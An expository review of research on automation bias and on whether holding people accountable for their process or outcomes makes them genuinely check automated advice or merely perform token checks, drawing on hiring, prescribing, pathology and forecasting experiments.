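# Accountability and the checking of automated advice: looking careful versus being careful

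## What counts as checking automated advice, and what it means to be accountable

Automated advice is a recommendation, alert or answer from a machine that a person may follow or reject. Hospital software warns doctors about prescriptions, cockpit systems report faults to pilots, and chatbots answer questions from customers and staff. Recipients can usually check the advice against other evidence before acting, but often do not. One proposed remedy is to make them accountable, so that they expect to have to justify their decisions to somebody. Since the 1990s, psychologists have studied whether this leads people to check more. A harder question is whether the extra checking finds errors or only makes the user look careful.

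Checking, or verifying, automated advice means consulting other evidence to test the advice before acting on it. Suppose a recruiter must choose five of sixty applicants to interview. A program has ranked them, and she has a file on each with a CV, a letter and references. If she compares the top candidates' files with the ranking before sending the invitations, she is checking the advice. If she invites the top five without opening the files, she is using the ranking in place of the evidence.

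*Automation bias* (1998), a study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues of pilots flying simulated scenarios, uses the psychological term in its title for errors that arise when people treat automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing" (a heuristic is a mental shortcut). In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the automated aid did not report it. For example, a recruiter fails to notice that an applicant lacks the licence the job requires because the program did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows wrong advice although better evidence contradicts it. For example, a recruiter invites an applicant whom the program ranked first, although his file shows that he has no relevant experience. Research on hiring has taken over both terms from aviation, for instance in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of how people follow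 automated advice about applicants.

Following bad advice is a sign of bias only if better evidence was within reach. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) defines this as information that someone with the training for the role could recognise as contradicting the machine. Evidence does not count if the workload or the design of the system puts it out of practical reach. A recruiter who has one afternoon to review two thousand files may therefore make many errors without being biased.

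### Leaving the evidence unread, and reading it without effect

Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. In the weak form, people follow the machine's advice without consulting accessible evidence against it. In the strong form, they know of the contrary evidence and follow the advice anyway. The recruiter with the unopened files shows weak bias. A colleague shows strong bias if she reads the file, sees that the top candidate has never done the work, and concludes that the program must have information she lacks.

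Skitka raised the underlying question earlier, in *Automation*, a report to NASA on several years of experiments. The question was whether people who make commission errors fail to seek out other information, or notice it and discount it. To find out, Skitka wrote scenarios that showed the automated reading and the ordinary gauge reading side by side, each with its reliability printed as a percentage. A participant who preferred the automated reading when it was less reliable could not claim to have overlooked the gauge.

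For the weak form, Jovchevski and colleagues cite *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell and colleagues, 2017). In this experiment, 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system whose alerts sometimes missed an error and sometimes flagged one that didn't exist. Compared with prescribing unaided, incorrect support increased omission errors by 33.3% and commission errors by 65.8% in the simpler scenarios. Lyell and colleagues attributed the commission errors partly to students looking at less of the information that could have exposed the false alert. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors, which helps to explain why people rely on such systems.

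The strong form is harder to demonstrate. Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in a study that Jovchevski and colleagues use as their main case, asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without help from an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts adopted a recommendation that contradicted their own independent assessment. The change improved the estimate 29 times. In the other 38 cases, about 7% of all assisted estimates, the experts replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one, and only these cases count as automation bias. A pathologist who follows the AI twice in the same frame of mind could therefore be counted as biased on one sample but not the other, depending on whether the AI was right.

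Jovchevski and colleagues define overtrust as relying on a system more than its actual performance warrants. This is their reply to the objection that such experts may simply have been unsure of themselves, in which case deferring to a good system was rational. On their definition, a user's confidence may cause overtrust but is not part of what overtrust means. The reply defends the concept but does not show how common overtrust is. Their better evidence comes from a game that Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) ran. Each participant studied another player's record, judged whether that player would cooperate, and then decided whether to cooperate themselves. Among those who had judged the other player very unlikely to cooperate, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same advice from a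 human expert had no significant effect. The participants who followed the AI-labelled advice had already looked at the evidence and drawn the right kind of conclusion from it, so a failure to look cannot explain their mistake.

If the two forms are distinct, accountability might correct the first without affecting the second. A recruiter who expects her manager to ask why she chose these five has a reason to read the files, and if her only mistake was not reading them, that may be enough. Her colleague has already read the file. Expecting questions might make her take it more seriously, but it might equally make her rely on the ranking, which is easy to cite in her own defence. Jovchevski and colleagues mention a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but still preferred to use it because it lowered the personal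 and professional risk of their decisions. They attribute this preference to institutional incentives and distinguish it from automation bias proper. Such incentives matter at least as much as the bias when trying to improve decisions by making people accountable.

### How researchers measure checking

A final decision shows very little about how the person reached it. Suppose the recruiter invites the program's first choice. She may have read his file and agreed with the program, read it and missed the gap in his employment, noticed the gap and let it pass, or never opened the file. An experimenter who records only whether her choice matched the advice will record the same result in all four cases. Disagreement is no easier to interpret, because a recruiter who dislikes software can reject the program's first choice without reading his file.

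Many experiments record exactly this, however. Where the judgement is a number, the usual measure is the weight of advice, which expresses how far a person moves from a first estimate towards the machine's:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If the recruiter first scores an applicant at 40, the program gives 80 and she settles on 70, the weight is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. A weight of 0 means she ignored the program, and 1 means she adopted its score. She could reach 0.75 by carefully rereading the file or by moving her score most of the way towards the program's without reopening the file.

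Accuracy has the same limitation. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed to be a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. These large drops leave little doubt that bad advice changed the ratings, but they cannot show whether the readers examined the image less closely or examined it and then deferred to the suggestion.

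Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research on how users respond when a chatbot gives a plausible but false answer, especially chatbots that companies, hospitals and public bodies offer in their own name. They distinguish scepticism (recognising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (whether the answer affects the decision). They also separate attempted from successful verification, because a user can consult another source and still miss the error. All 18 studies in their table examine reliance, six examine verification and two examine scepticism. The count of six is generous, because the outcomes listed for one of them, an experiment on chatbots that express uncertainty, are self-reported reliance and the accuracy of answers. Blanchard and colleagues say that researchers aim their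 interventions at scepticism and checking, but measure reliance and infer the steps in between.

The simplest direct measure of checking is a log of which sources a person opened and for how long. For the recruiter, it would record that she opened file 12 and kept it on screen for ninety seconds. In a study that Blanchard and colleagues single out, Liu and colleagues (2026) analysed the interaction logs of 77 people whose chatbot gave them plausible misinformation. People who relied heavily on the chatbot tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip the initial reading of the task and return to the chatbot repeatedly. Other experimenters count follow-up questions, which is a looser measure because a user can ask the same chatbot whether it is sure without consulting any other evidence.

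The easiest method is to ask people whether they checked, but people want to appear conscientious, and they may not know how well they did. Spatharioti and colleagues, whose study is also in Blanchard and colleagues' table, compared AI-based and conventional search. Participants found the AI tool more satisfying even when it led them to less accurate decisions.

A log showing that someone opened a file does not establish that they read it. A token check is a visible act of checking that could hardly change the decision, such as clicking through all ten files in twenty seconds after drafting the invitations. A person who genuinely checks is trying to find errors, and the result can change what they do. To distinguish the two, an experimenter needs to use advice with known errors and record both the search and the decision. In the recruitment experiment *Check the box!*, the intensity of participants'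 verification influenced the quality of their decisions, but researchers need to show such a link in each study.

### Accountability, responsibility and belief in oneself

Accountability is the expectation of having to justify one's judgements or actions to someone else. Responsibility is having a duty to do a task or achieve a result, even if nobody ever asks about it. The owner of a small firm who hires her own staff is responsible for the choice but accountable to nobody. A temporary worker who forwards the program's list and must explain it to an auditor is accountable for a choice she may not regard as hers.

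Cummings, in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, warns that computer systems may weaken a user's sense of moral agency and responsibility, which could erode accountability. Skitka measured something close to this by asking participants, after a simulated flying task, whether the automated aid had allowed them to "off-load responsibility". Those who agreed more strongly had made more errors of both kinds. But they answered after making the errors, so some may have been explaining a poor performance to themselves.

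Accountability varies with what the audience judges. Under outcome accountability, the recruiter's manager looks at whether the people she hired did well, so a careless recruiter with a good program can pass for years. Under process accountability, the manager asks how she reached the shortlist, including which files she read and what she did when a file and the ranking disagreed. Courts have applied something like process accountability to lawyers. Blanchard and colleagues note that courts in several jurisdictions have sanctioned attorneys for filings with citations that an AI system had invented, and have treated the fault as a failure of professional verification, not as an excusable error of the tool.

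The accountability an experimenter imposes may also differ from felt accountability, which is how accountable a person reports being. In a study of pilots by Mosier and colleagues, imposed accountability had no significant effect on performance, but the differences they found afterwards were associated with how accountable the pilots felt. A person who feels watched may also turn to impression management, which means acting to shape what an audience thinks of her, for example by making token checks.

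Three further, easily confused terms concern what users believe about themselves. Self-efficacy is the belief that one can carry out a given task, whether that is making the decision or checking the advice. The recruiter can be certain that she can expose a false reference by telephoning the previous employer, yet doubt that she can rank sixty people. Self-confidence is the belief that one's own answer or ability is good, as when she thinks the shortlist she has drawn up is strong. Research on automation usually measures self-confidence. Self-trust is the willingness to let one's own judgement stand when the advice conflicts with it, as when the program disagrees with her shortlist and she sends her own list anyway. Few studies measure self-trust under that name. The players in Klingbeil and colleagues' game who expected no cooperation but cooperated on an AI's advice lacked self-trust at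 that moment, however sure they had been beforehand.

### The claim in the *International AI Safety Report*

A reader who wants an authoritative statement on accountability and automation bias will probably find the one in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped to prepare. The statement is part of one sentence, in which Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that the size and persistence of automation bias "appear to vary by task, interface, and accountability".

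The wording is cautious, and the evidence cited for it justifies the caution. The sentence cites *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017), a systematic review of earlier research. The conclusion in its abstract is about mental effort rather than accountability. It says that automation bias seems to depend on how much mental work a decision demands, and it recommends reducing that load. Lyell and Coiera also describe a fragmented literature in which few studies reported whether the bias was statistically significant against a control condition. Bengio and colleagues cite a specific experiment for the influence of effort and attitude, but nothing comparable for accountability. In that experiment, 2,784 people did an annotation task, and they corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work or when they thought well of AI.

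Bengio and colleagues later list greater human accountability among the remedies that researchers have proposed outside AI. They again support this with two literature reviews, one of which, *Automation bias* (Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, 2011), concentrates on healthcare. They also cite *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000), an experiment on precisely this question, but they cite it for other points, namely that users miss what a system fails to flag and act on its wrong advice, and that a preference for mental shortcuts predicts the bias.

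## Why accountability could produce real checking, token checking or deference

People who have to justify a decision may think harder about it, or they may look for an answer that nobody will criticise. Most psychologists who try to predict which will happen start from the work of Philip Tetlock, whose early experiments on accountability involved no machines. Sluga, in *Hour of Judgment*, a dissertation on decision-making under accountability, calls Tetlock's theory the most influential in the field. The theory mainly assumes that people want the approval of whoever is judging them and want to avoid mental effort. How they act on these wishes depends on whether they know the audience's views and whether they have already committed themselves.

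### How people cope with having to justify themselves

If people know what the audience thinks and have not yet taken a position, the easiest way to win approval is to adopt the audience's view. If they do not know the audience's view, they have to anticipate objections from several sides, which Tetlock calls pre-emptive self-criticism. Once they have committed themselves, changing their minds would look weak, so they put their effort into defending what they have already said or done, which Tetlock calls defensive bolstering.

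In *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989) tested all three predictions. They asked 325 people for their opinions on affirmative action, university tuition, a freeze on nuclear weapons and the death penalty. Some answered anonymously. Others expected to justify their opinions to another participant in a recorded conversation, and the experimenters described this partner as liberal, as conservative or not at all. Some participants wrote down their thoughts before stating an opinion, and the rest did so afterwards.

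Trained coders scored the written thoughts for complexity on a scale from 1 to 7. A score of 1 meant that the writer saw only one side of the issue, and 3 meant that they recognised at least two. Among people who wrote their thoughts first, the average was 1.56 for those who answered anonymously and 2.05 for those facing a partner with unknown views. A partner with known views made much less difference. Among people who had already stated an opinion, a partner with unknown views lowered the average from 1.64 to 1.39.

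Participants shifted their opinions towards the views of a known audience. On a seven-point scale where higher numbers were more liberal, people who wrote down their thoughts first averaged 4.80 when anonymous, 5.49 when they expected a liberal partner and 4.37 when they expected a conservative one. Tetlock and colleagues had expected a quick reflex that would appear whether or not people had time to think, but the shift disappeared among those who gave their opinions straight away. They concluded that participants had worked out how the partner saw the issue and absorbed some of that view.

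People can work hard and still defer to automated advice. A recruiter whose manager likes the ranking program might read every file and, while reading, persuade herself to see the applicants as the program does. She would look diligent in a log of her activity, although her manager's preference had determined her conclusions.

The experiment differs from checking automated advice, however. Opinions on the death penalty have no correct answer, participants had nothing to look up, and even the most self-critical group scored far below the middle of the scale. Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, points out that much of the research concerns people dealing with other people, and that it is unclear whether the findings apply to people dealing with machines. The theory predicts how hard people will think, but predicting that they will open another source requires a further assumption.

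### When accountability improves thinking

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces bias, has no effect or makes bias worse. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on government ethics, summarises the conditions for open-minded thinking. Before forming an opinion, people must learn that they are accountable to an audience whose views they do not know and which they believe is well informed and interested in accuracy. Beck's (2017) interview with Tetlock, *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, adds that people must respect the audience and regard its questions as legitimate. Research up to 1999 also suggested that accountability works better when the audience asks how people reached a decision than when it asks how the decision turned out, though later experiments have qualified this finding.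 These conditions are demanding, and Tetlock told Beck that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement.

For automated advice, the timing condition probably means that users must know they are accountable before the advice appears, because the advice gives them a ready-made opinion. In an earlier experiment by Tetlock that Sluga describes, accountability reduced the undue influence of the first information people saw, but only if they knew they were accountable before seeing any evidence. A recruiter who hears on Friday that an auditor will ask about the invitations she sent on Wednesday has more reason to search the files for signs that the ranking was right than to test it. The evidence that accountability makes people defend earlier decisions is mixed, though. Sluga cites a well-known finding that it makes people commit more heavily to a failing course of action, but also a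 later failed attempt to replicate that finding.

It is hard to keep an evaluator's views hidden at work. Suppose the recruiter's firm has paid a great deal for the program and her manager has publicly praised it. She knows it is safer to follow the program's ranking, because if the new employee turns out badly she can say she used the approved system, whereas she alone would be blamed for a bad hire she made by overruling it. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe how standard practices give people this "political cover" whether or not the practices work. They also identify a weakness in the laboratory evidence. Most experimenters who made people accountable for their reasoning did not tell them what the evaluator would count as good reasoning, whereas organisations usually have rules about it. The self-critical thinking seen in the laboratory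 may depend on an uncertainty that few employees have.

*Do the Right Thing*, a study of advertising-agency staff, supports this concern. In a simulated meeting about advertising copy, accountability could lead people to emphasise either the most accurate information or whatever was acceptable to the groups they answered to. This bias could also work against the machine. If the recruiter knew that a manager distrusted the program, the recruiter would have a reason to overrule it even when it was right.

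Adding a second audience with a different preference can offset the influence of an audience whose preference is known. Sluga gives the example of managers who inflate their staff's ratings because they have to face the people they rate. Some firms therefore make managers defend their ratings to a committee as well. Similarly, an outside auditor with no stake in the ranking program could make it harder for the recruiter to guess the safe answer.

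A well-informed audience can tell a good check from a bad one. A manager who knows nothing about recruitment may just count how many files the recruiter opened, and she can satisfy him with a few minutes of clicking. Being well informed does not guarantee an interest in accuracy, since a manager may understand recruitment thoroughly and still care mostly about how quickly the vacancies are filled.

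Legitimacy here means that people accept the audience's right to question them. According to Tetlock's review, as quoted by Beck, people who sense that an illegitimate audience wants to influence them may insist more strongly on their own views or lose interest in the task. A recruiter who thinks the audit exists to catch her out might reject the program's advice on principle, or click through the files without reading them. Small differences in wording may be enough to provoke these reactions. Patil and colleagues contrast a demand to justify or defend one's views with a request to "help us to understand" them.

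*Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* applies this reasoning to AI advice. It argues that teachers feel less answerable when nobody has decided who checks the output and "the model suggested it" can pass as an explanation. On this view, a school should name the person responsible and say what the review will cover before teachers make their decisions.

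Even ideal accountability cannot supply missing knowledge. An accounting dissertation summarised in *1993 Outstanding ABO Dissertation* separates biases caused by lack of effort from biases caused by what a person knows. Accountability stopped MBA students from giving too much weight to the latest information, but it had no effect on the curse of knowledge, the difficulty of setting aside what one already knows when judging what others could have known. A user of automated advice who makes the effort to open another source can sometimes gain the missing knowledge. But if the recruiter cannot tell a genuine engineering certificate from a worthless one, examining it for longer because she expects an audit will not help her.

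The conditions plausibly influence how carefully people check, but meeting them does not guarantee careful checking. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* found that neither process nor outcome accountability improved people's moral judgements, and concluded that a convincing theory of how accountability reduces bias "remains elusive".

### When a real check pays and when a token check pays better

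The theory leaves open how strong the wish for approval must be before it changes what people do. A simple calculation can show where those changes would occur. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Suppose that one recommendation in ten is wrong and that a genuine check always finds the error. The user rates the effort of a check as 1 and the harm from a missed error as 5 on the same scale. Checking one recommendation therefore prevents an average harm of 0.5 (a tenth of 5) but takes an effort of 1. Even a user who is neither lazy nor biased would be better off accepting the advice unchecked.

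If she becomes accountable for outcomes and loses 20 for each missed error, a check is worthwhile because it saves her 2 on average, more than the 1 she still gives up to do it. With these numbers, checking becomes worthwhile only when the loss exceeds 10. An employer who raises the loss from 5 to 9 would make the user more anxious without giving her a reason to check.

In the next case, the loss is 5 again and an audience gives the user 1.5 in credit for each check it can see. A genuine check now brings her 0.5 in avoided losses and 1.5 in credit, less the cost of 1, for a net gain of 1.0. A token check, such as opening the file and closing it again, finds nothing, but it earns the same credit and costs only 0.2, for a net gain of 1.3.

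| Average net gain per recommendation | Missed error costs 5, no audience | Missed error costs 20, no credit for visible checks | Missed error costs 5, visible check earns 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Genuine check | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Token check | −0.2 | −0.2 | 1.3 |

Both forms of accountability raise the value of a genuine check to 1.0, but a token check is more attractive than a genuine one only when the audience rewards appearances. Patil and colleagues report a similar worry among managers, that employees judged on their methods will pretend to follow the approved procedure. Sceptics call this "cosmetic compliance".

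The audience can defend itself by learning to recognise token checks. If it detects one in five and gives no credit for those, the expected credit for a token check falls from 1.5 to 1.2 and the net gain to 1.0, the same as for a genuine check. At higher detection rates, the genuine check has the larger net gain. If the audience also deducts 1.5 for every token check it detects, the break-even rate drops to one in ten. A well-informed audience therefore matters a great deal, because it can make genuine checking the better choice by detecting only some of the token checks.

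An employer who rewards visible checks can still get real ones, even without detecting pretence, if users bear enough of the loss from their mistakes. Once a user's loss from a missed error exceeds 8, the losses that a genuine check avoids outweigh the 0.8 that the user would save by only pretending. In practice, however, users may also be penalized for errors that no reasonable check could have found.

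Accountability can produce deference when users are penalised for disagreeing with the tool. Suppose an employer favours the tool so strongly that the user loses 3 by overruling it, even when she is right. With the loss for a missed error back at 5, finding an error now saves her only 2, so a genuine check saves 0.2 on average, far less than the effort it takes. If the penalty for overruling the tool rises above 5, she is better off letting an error through even after she has found it. To an observer, this would look like the strong form of automation bias, even though she may not overestimate the tool at all.

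### Telling genuine checking from the appearance of it

The calculation assumes that every recommendation is equally likely to be wrong, but users often have clues about which ones are. An applicant's dates may not add up, or the program may rank someone highly for a job unlike any he has done. A user who wants to find errors will focus on these cases, while one who wants credit for checking can open the shortest files.

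Suppose two users each receive 100 recommendations, 10 of which are wrong, and each checks 40. The first finds 8 errors and the second finds 4. Anyone who picks 40 items at random and checks them properly will find 4 errors on average, so the second user has done no better than chance. The first could have been lucky, but the probability of finding at least 8 errors by picking at random is below 1%. A researcher who recorded only the amount of checking would give both users the same score.

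Selective checking also makes sense under the costs given earlier. Of the 40 items the first user checked, one in five was wrong, so if a missed error costs 20, each check saved her 4 on average. The 60 items she left alone contained only 2 errors, so checking them would have saved about 0.67 each, less than the cost of a check. Effective accountability may therefore leave most advice unchecked, and an employer who insisted on checking everything would waste a good deal of effort.

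A low score is harder to interpret than a high one. The second user may have chosen her 40 items carelessly, or she may have opened the files containing all 8 errors that the first user found but noticed only 4. To tell these apart, the experimenter needs a record of which items she opened as well as which errors she reported. Wrong advice must also differ visibly from right advice before anyone checks it, or even the most conscientious user will score at the chance rate.

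Another test is to remove the audience. Tetlock described to Beck what he calls elastic-band shifts, in which people move towards the audience's view and snap back once the audience has gone. Token checks should disappear in the same way, because without an audience they take effort and bring no benefit. An experimenter could tell users that their manager will review the first fifty decisions but not the next fifty, keep the consequences of errors the same, and compare the logs. If users stop checking after the fiftieth decision, they were checking for the audience, though their earlier checks may still have found real errors.

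The final decisions provide further evidence, because genuine checking should lead users to reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice. Someone who wants to appear independent can simply reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. If 10 of 100 recommendations are wrong and she rejects every second one without looking, she will reject about 5 wrong ones and 45 right ones. Researchers who presented only wrong advice would mistake her for a careful checker.

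Timing matters too, because a check can change a decision only if it comes before the decision. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, accountable people who had already stated an opinion produced simpler and more one-sided thoughts than people who had stated one anonymously. A recruiter who reads the files after sending the invitations probably thinks in a similar way, even if she reads them closely. But a user who has formed a tentative view may still check it and change her mind, so it helps to record how often late checks lead to reversals.

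### The objection that the two motives can coincide

Wanting to look careful often leads to the same behaviour as wanting to find errors, although the argument so far assumes that the two differ. A recruiter who wants to impress a demanding manager may read the files properly because that seems the surest way to look competent. Tetlock's theory depends on this possibility, since it explains self-critical thinking as a way to win the approval of an audience whose views people cannot guess.

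The 1989 experiment offers some direct support. Among people who wrote their thoughts before taking a position and expected a partner with unknown views, those with more social anxiety produced more complex thoughts. Worry about the impression they would make seems to have gone together with harder thinking. This is weak evidence, because the group had only about forty people and most of the study's other predictions about personality failed. Among people who had already committed to a position and faced a conservative partner, social anxiety went with simpler and more defensive thinking. The same worry could apparently lead to self-criticism or self-justification, depending on whether people felt it before or after taking a position.

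Tetlock and colleagues did not try to separate the motives completely. Accountable participants who had already taken a position may have been reducing their own discomfort or preparing to look good in the conversation, and the researchers regarded these explanations as complementary. Similarly, in the cost example, a user who cares only about credit may still make real checks. She ignores the 0.5 in avoided losses, so a genuine check is worth only 0.5 to her, against 1.3 for an undetected token check. But once the audience detects more than about 53% of token checks, a genuine check is worth more even to her, so she will make one.

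The objection limits what researchers can conclude about motives, but they can still judge the checking itself. If, before deciding, a user concentrates on doubtful items, rejects the wrong advice and keeps the right advice, her checking is genuine in the sense that matters for the decision, even if she does it only to impress her manager. Researchers can also remove the audience to test whether the checking depends on being watched. But a user who keeps checking alone may have started only to look careful and continued out of habit.

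## Experiments comparing accountability for process and for outcome

An employer who wants staff to check automated advice can hold them accountable for their process or for the outcome. Psychologists have compared the two for decades, and their experiments are the main support for the common view that accountability for process works better. Most participants had no automated aid, so any lesson about checking automated advice is an inference.

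Patil and colleagues review the laboratory evidence up to 2014, most of which favours process accountability. People who expected to explain their methods were less likely than people who answered for results to keep investing in a failing project, and they gave more realistic probabilities. In an experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo (2002), participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform. According to *What I do or how I do it* (2021), an article on accountability and the willingness to try new methods, participants accountable for process worked more systematically and predicted more accurately than those accountable for outcomes.

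### The missing comparison with no accountability

*Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality* (Siegel-Jacobs and Yates, 1996) reports one of the most cited experiments, in which participants were asked to select jurors for a fictional court case. According to Patil and colleagues, the process group expected an interview about how it had reached its judgements. The outcome group expected the experimenters to compare its answers with a statistical model's predictions and to pay a bonus for good answers.

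The process group used more of the information about the potential jurors. This made their choices more accurate only when the information was relevant to the case, and they were also more likely to use irrelevant information. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects confidence but neither accuracy, nor strategy use*, point to a third group, which faced no accountability. Compared with that group, process accountability did not improve overall accuracy. It improved only calibration in one experiment (events that people called 70% likely happened closer to 70% of the time) and only discrimination in the other (people gave clearly different probabilities to events that did and did not happen).

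Many other experimenters left out the group without accountability, which makes their results hard to interpret. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people misjudge by 5 points on average when nobody will question them, by 5 when they must explain their process and by 6 when they must answer for the outcome. An experimenter who compares only the last two groups will conclude that process accountability reduces errors, even though the errors are just as large without any accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues suspect that something like this explains some of the published results.

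Siegel-Jacobs and Yates proposed that outcome accountability might do harm because people judged on results they cannot fully control may become so anxious that they think rigidly. People who must explain their method, by contrast, can feel safe as long as the method is defensible. If this is right, a firm that now judges its recruiters on results might gain by asking about their methods instead. A firm that now holds its recruiters accountable for neither has less reason to expect that asking about methods would help.

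### Tasks that analysis helps and tasks that it does not

A different explanation is that people who must explain how they reached a judgement analyse the evidence more carefully. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (De Langhe, Van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies that tested this by having people judge cases from several cues. As in the juror experiment, the process group expected an interview and the outcome group could earn a bonus. The process group made better judgements than the outcome group in elemental tasks, where each cue contributes separately to the answer, but not in configural tasks, where the effect of one cue depends on the others.

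Reviewers disagree about whether outcome accountability improved performance in the configural tasks. Patil and colleagues write that it did, while Hoffmann and colleagues report no difference in accuracy between the groups. The abstract by de Langhe and colleagues supports only the weaker claim that the advantage of process accountability disappeared. The effects also varied with people's analytical intelligence and thinking style. In the elemental task, process accountability helped people who scored low on a measure of rational thinking apply a rule more consistently. High scorers presumably had less to gain because they already reasoned that way.

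Hoffmann and colleagues then compared process accountability with no accountability on both kinds of task. Participants estimated the toxicity of pictured bugs, on a scale from 0 to 50, from the length of their legs, antennae and wings and the number of spots on their backs. With the features scored from 0 to 5 as a, b, c and d, the correct answers followed one of two rules:

additive rule: toxicity = 4a + 3b + 2c + d

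multiplicative rule: toxicity = (4a + 3b + 2c + d + 2abc + bcd) ÷ 8.5

Under the additive rule, one more point on feature a always adds 4 to the toxicity. Under the multiplicative rule, it adds about 0.5 if b or c is zero, but about 6.4 if both are 5. People can learn the additive rule by working out how much each feature matters. With the multiplicative rule, they tend to do better by remembering similar bugs.

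The multiplicative experiment had 144 participants and the additive one had 110. Each participant made 250 practice estimates and learned the correct answer after every one. After 20 randomly chosen estimates, the process group had to explain the judgement, without stating the number, so that another person could reproduce it. The closer a reader could get to a participant's estimates from these explanations, the better the participant's chance of winning a €50 voucher. In the multiplicative experiment, a further group divided 20 estimates into the amounts contributed by each feature, to test whether putting a judgement into words had an effect by itself. Everyone then judged 15 new bugs four times without feedback.

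| Average error on the new bugs | Multiplicative rule | Additive rule |
|---|---|---|
| Explained 20 practice estimates | 6.2 | 6.2 |
| Divided 20 practice estimates into parts | 5.7 | no such group |
| Did neither | 5.5 | 5.8 |

Hoffmann and colleagues expected explanations to increase errors under the multiplicative rule and reduce them under the additive one. The process group made slightly larger errors in both experiments, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Explaining did not push people towards analysis either. Under the additive rule, a strategy of weighing each feature fitted the answers of 78% of the process group and 87% of the group that explained nothing.

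Explaining did lower confidence. Participants thought an estimate they had just explained was further from the truth than the ones they made immediately before and after it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. Their accuracy on the next bug did not change. A recruiter with similar doubts could open another file or phone a referee, but these participants had nothing else to consult.

The experiments are weak evidence against stronger forms of process accountability. Participants explained fewer than a tenth of their practice estimates, and Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that an interview might have put more pressure on participants than a written explanation. All the groups earned money for accuracy, so even those who explained nothing had a reason to care about the outcome. In a dissertation that includes experiments on learning from several cues and on insight puzzles, Sluga asks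 whether the effects of the two forms of accountability are robust or depend on conditions that researchers do not yet understand.

### Keeping or abandoning an established method

People who receive automated advice already have an answer and must decide whether to look further. The laboratory experiment in *What I do or how I do it* resembles this situation more closely than the bug task does. Business students ran a simulated lemonade stand for twenty rounds and tried to maximise their profit by choosing its location, prices and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described his settings and the profit he had made with them. The students could keep these settings or explore alternatives, especially in locations he had not tried.

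Some students expected a researcher to ask them to justify "the thinking process or strategy that you followed during the task". Others expected to justify "your result, the total profit that you obtained over the 20 rounds". A third group expected both questions and a fourth neither. At any given point, students accountable for their profit were 1.48 times as likely to stop exploring for good as students who were not. Accountability for strategy multiplied that chance by 0.61.

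Accountability for strategy increased the number of rounds that students spent exploring if they also had to justify their profit, but made no significant difference if they did not. As in the juror experiment, process accountability helped most clearly where it could offset the effect of outcome accountability.

The manipulation behind these results was weak. On a scale from 1 (totally false) to 7 (totally true), students rated whether they would have to justify their profit. Those told they would have to gave an average rating of 3.30, compared with 2.73 for the others. The researchers also excluded 16 of the 227 students because their answers did not match their instructions, and excluding people on this basis can make randomly assigned groups less comparable. In two accompanying surveys of 361 and 438 employees, people who felt more accountable for their process also reported more exploration,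 but such surveys cannot show which caused which.

An earlier experiment suggests that outcome accountability can have the opposite effect. Arkes, Dawes and Christensen (1986) gave participants a simple decision rule for a task in which no method could always be right. According to Patil and colleagues, those accountable for accuracy were less likely to use the rule and tried to do better by other means. The lemonade sellers may have kept the old settings because they could expect an acceptable profit from them, whereas people who know that a rule will sometimes fail may be tempted to look for something better. Nobody has tested this explanation by comparing the two tasks directly. Outcome accountability could therefore make people either more or less willing to follow a machine's advice, depending on whether they see it as a safe choice or as something to improve on, and they could respond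 either way without checking it first.

Holding people accountable for both process and outcome might avoid the weaknesses of either form alone. Chang and colleagues studied forecasters in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), amid a widespread worry that outcome accountability makes people too apprehensive to perform well. Forecasting suits such a test because predictions can eventually be checked against what happened. According to *What I do or how I do it*, forecasters who were accountable for both process and outcome outperformed those who were accountable for only one. That article's own evidence for a combined effect is mixed. Its first survey found one, its second did not, and the results of its lemonade experiment depended on how the researchers measured exploration.

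A meta-analysis of the experiments could help explain these inconsistencies. Vieider and Tetlock were conducting one when Patil and colleagues wrote their review. A meta-analysis by Sihag and Rijsdijk (2019) found that controls on process and on outcome reinforce each other in raising performance, but it covered management controls in organisations, so it does not show how much either form of accountability improves an individual's judgement.

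### What people infer from the questions they expect

Patil and colleagues argue that many of the experiments varied more than whether participants had to account for process or outcome. Participants accountable for process usually expected a conversation with someone interested in how they thought. Those accountable for outcomes often expected only a bonus, or an interview about why they had succeeded or failed. The process groups may have done better partly because they felt respected. However, the outcome groups, unlike the process groups, often knew what standard they had to meet.

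The lemonade experiment avoids part of this problem, because all the accountable students expected to face a researcher in another room. Those accountable only for profit still explored less. This suggests that what people are questioned about matters in itself, although the weak manipulation makes it hard to say how much.

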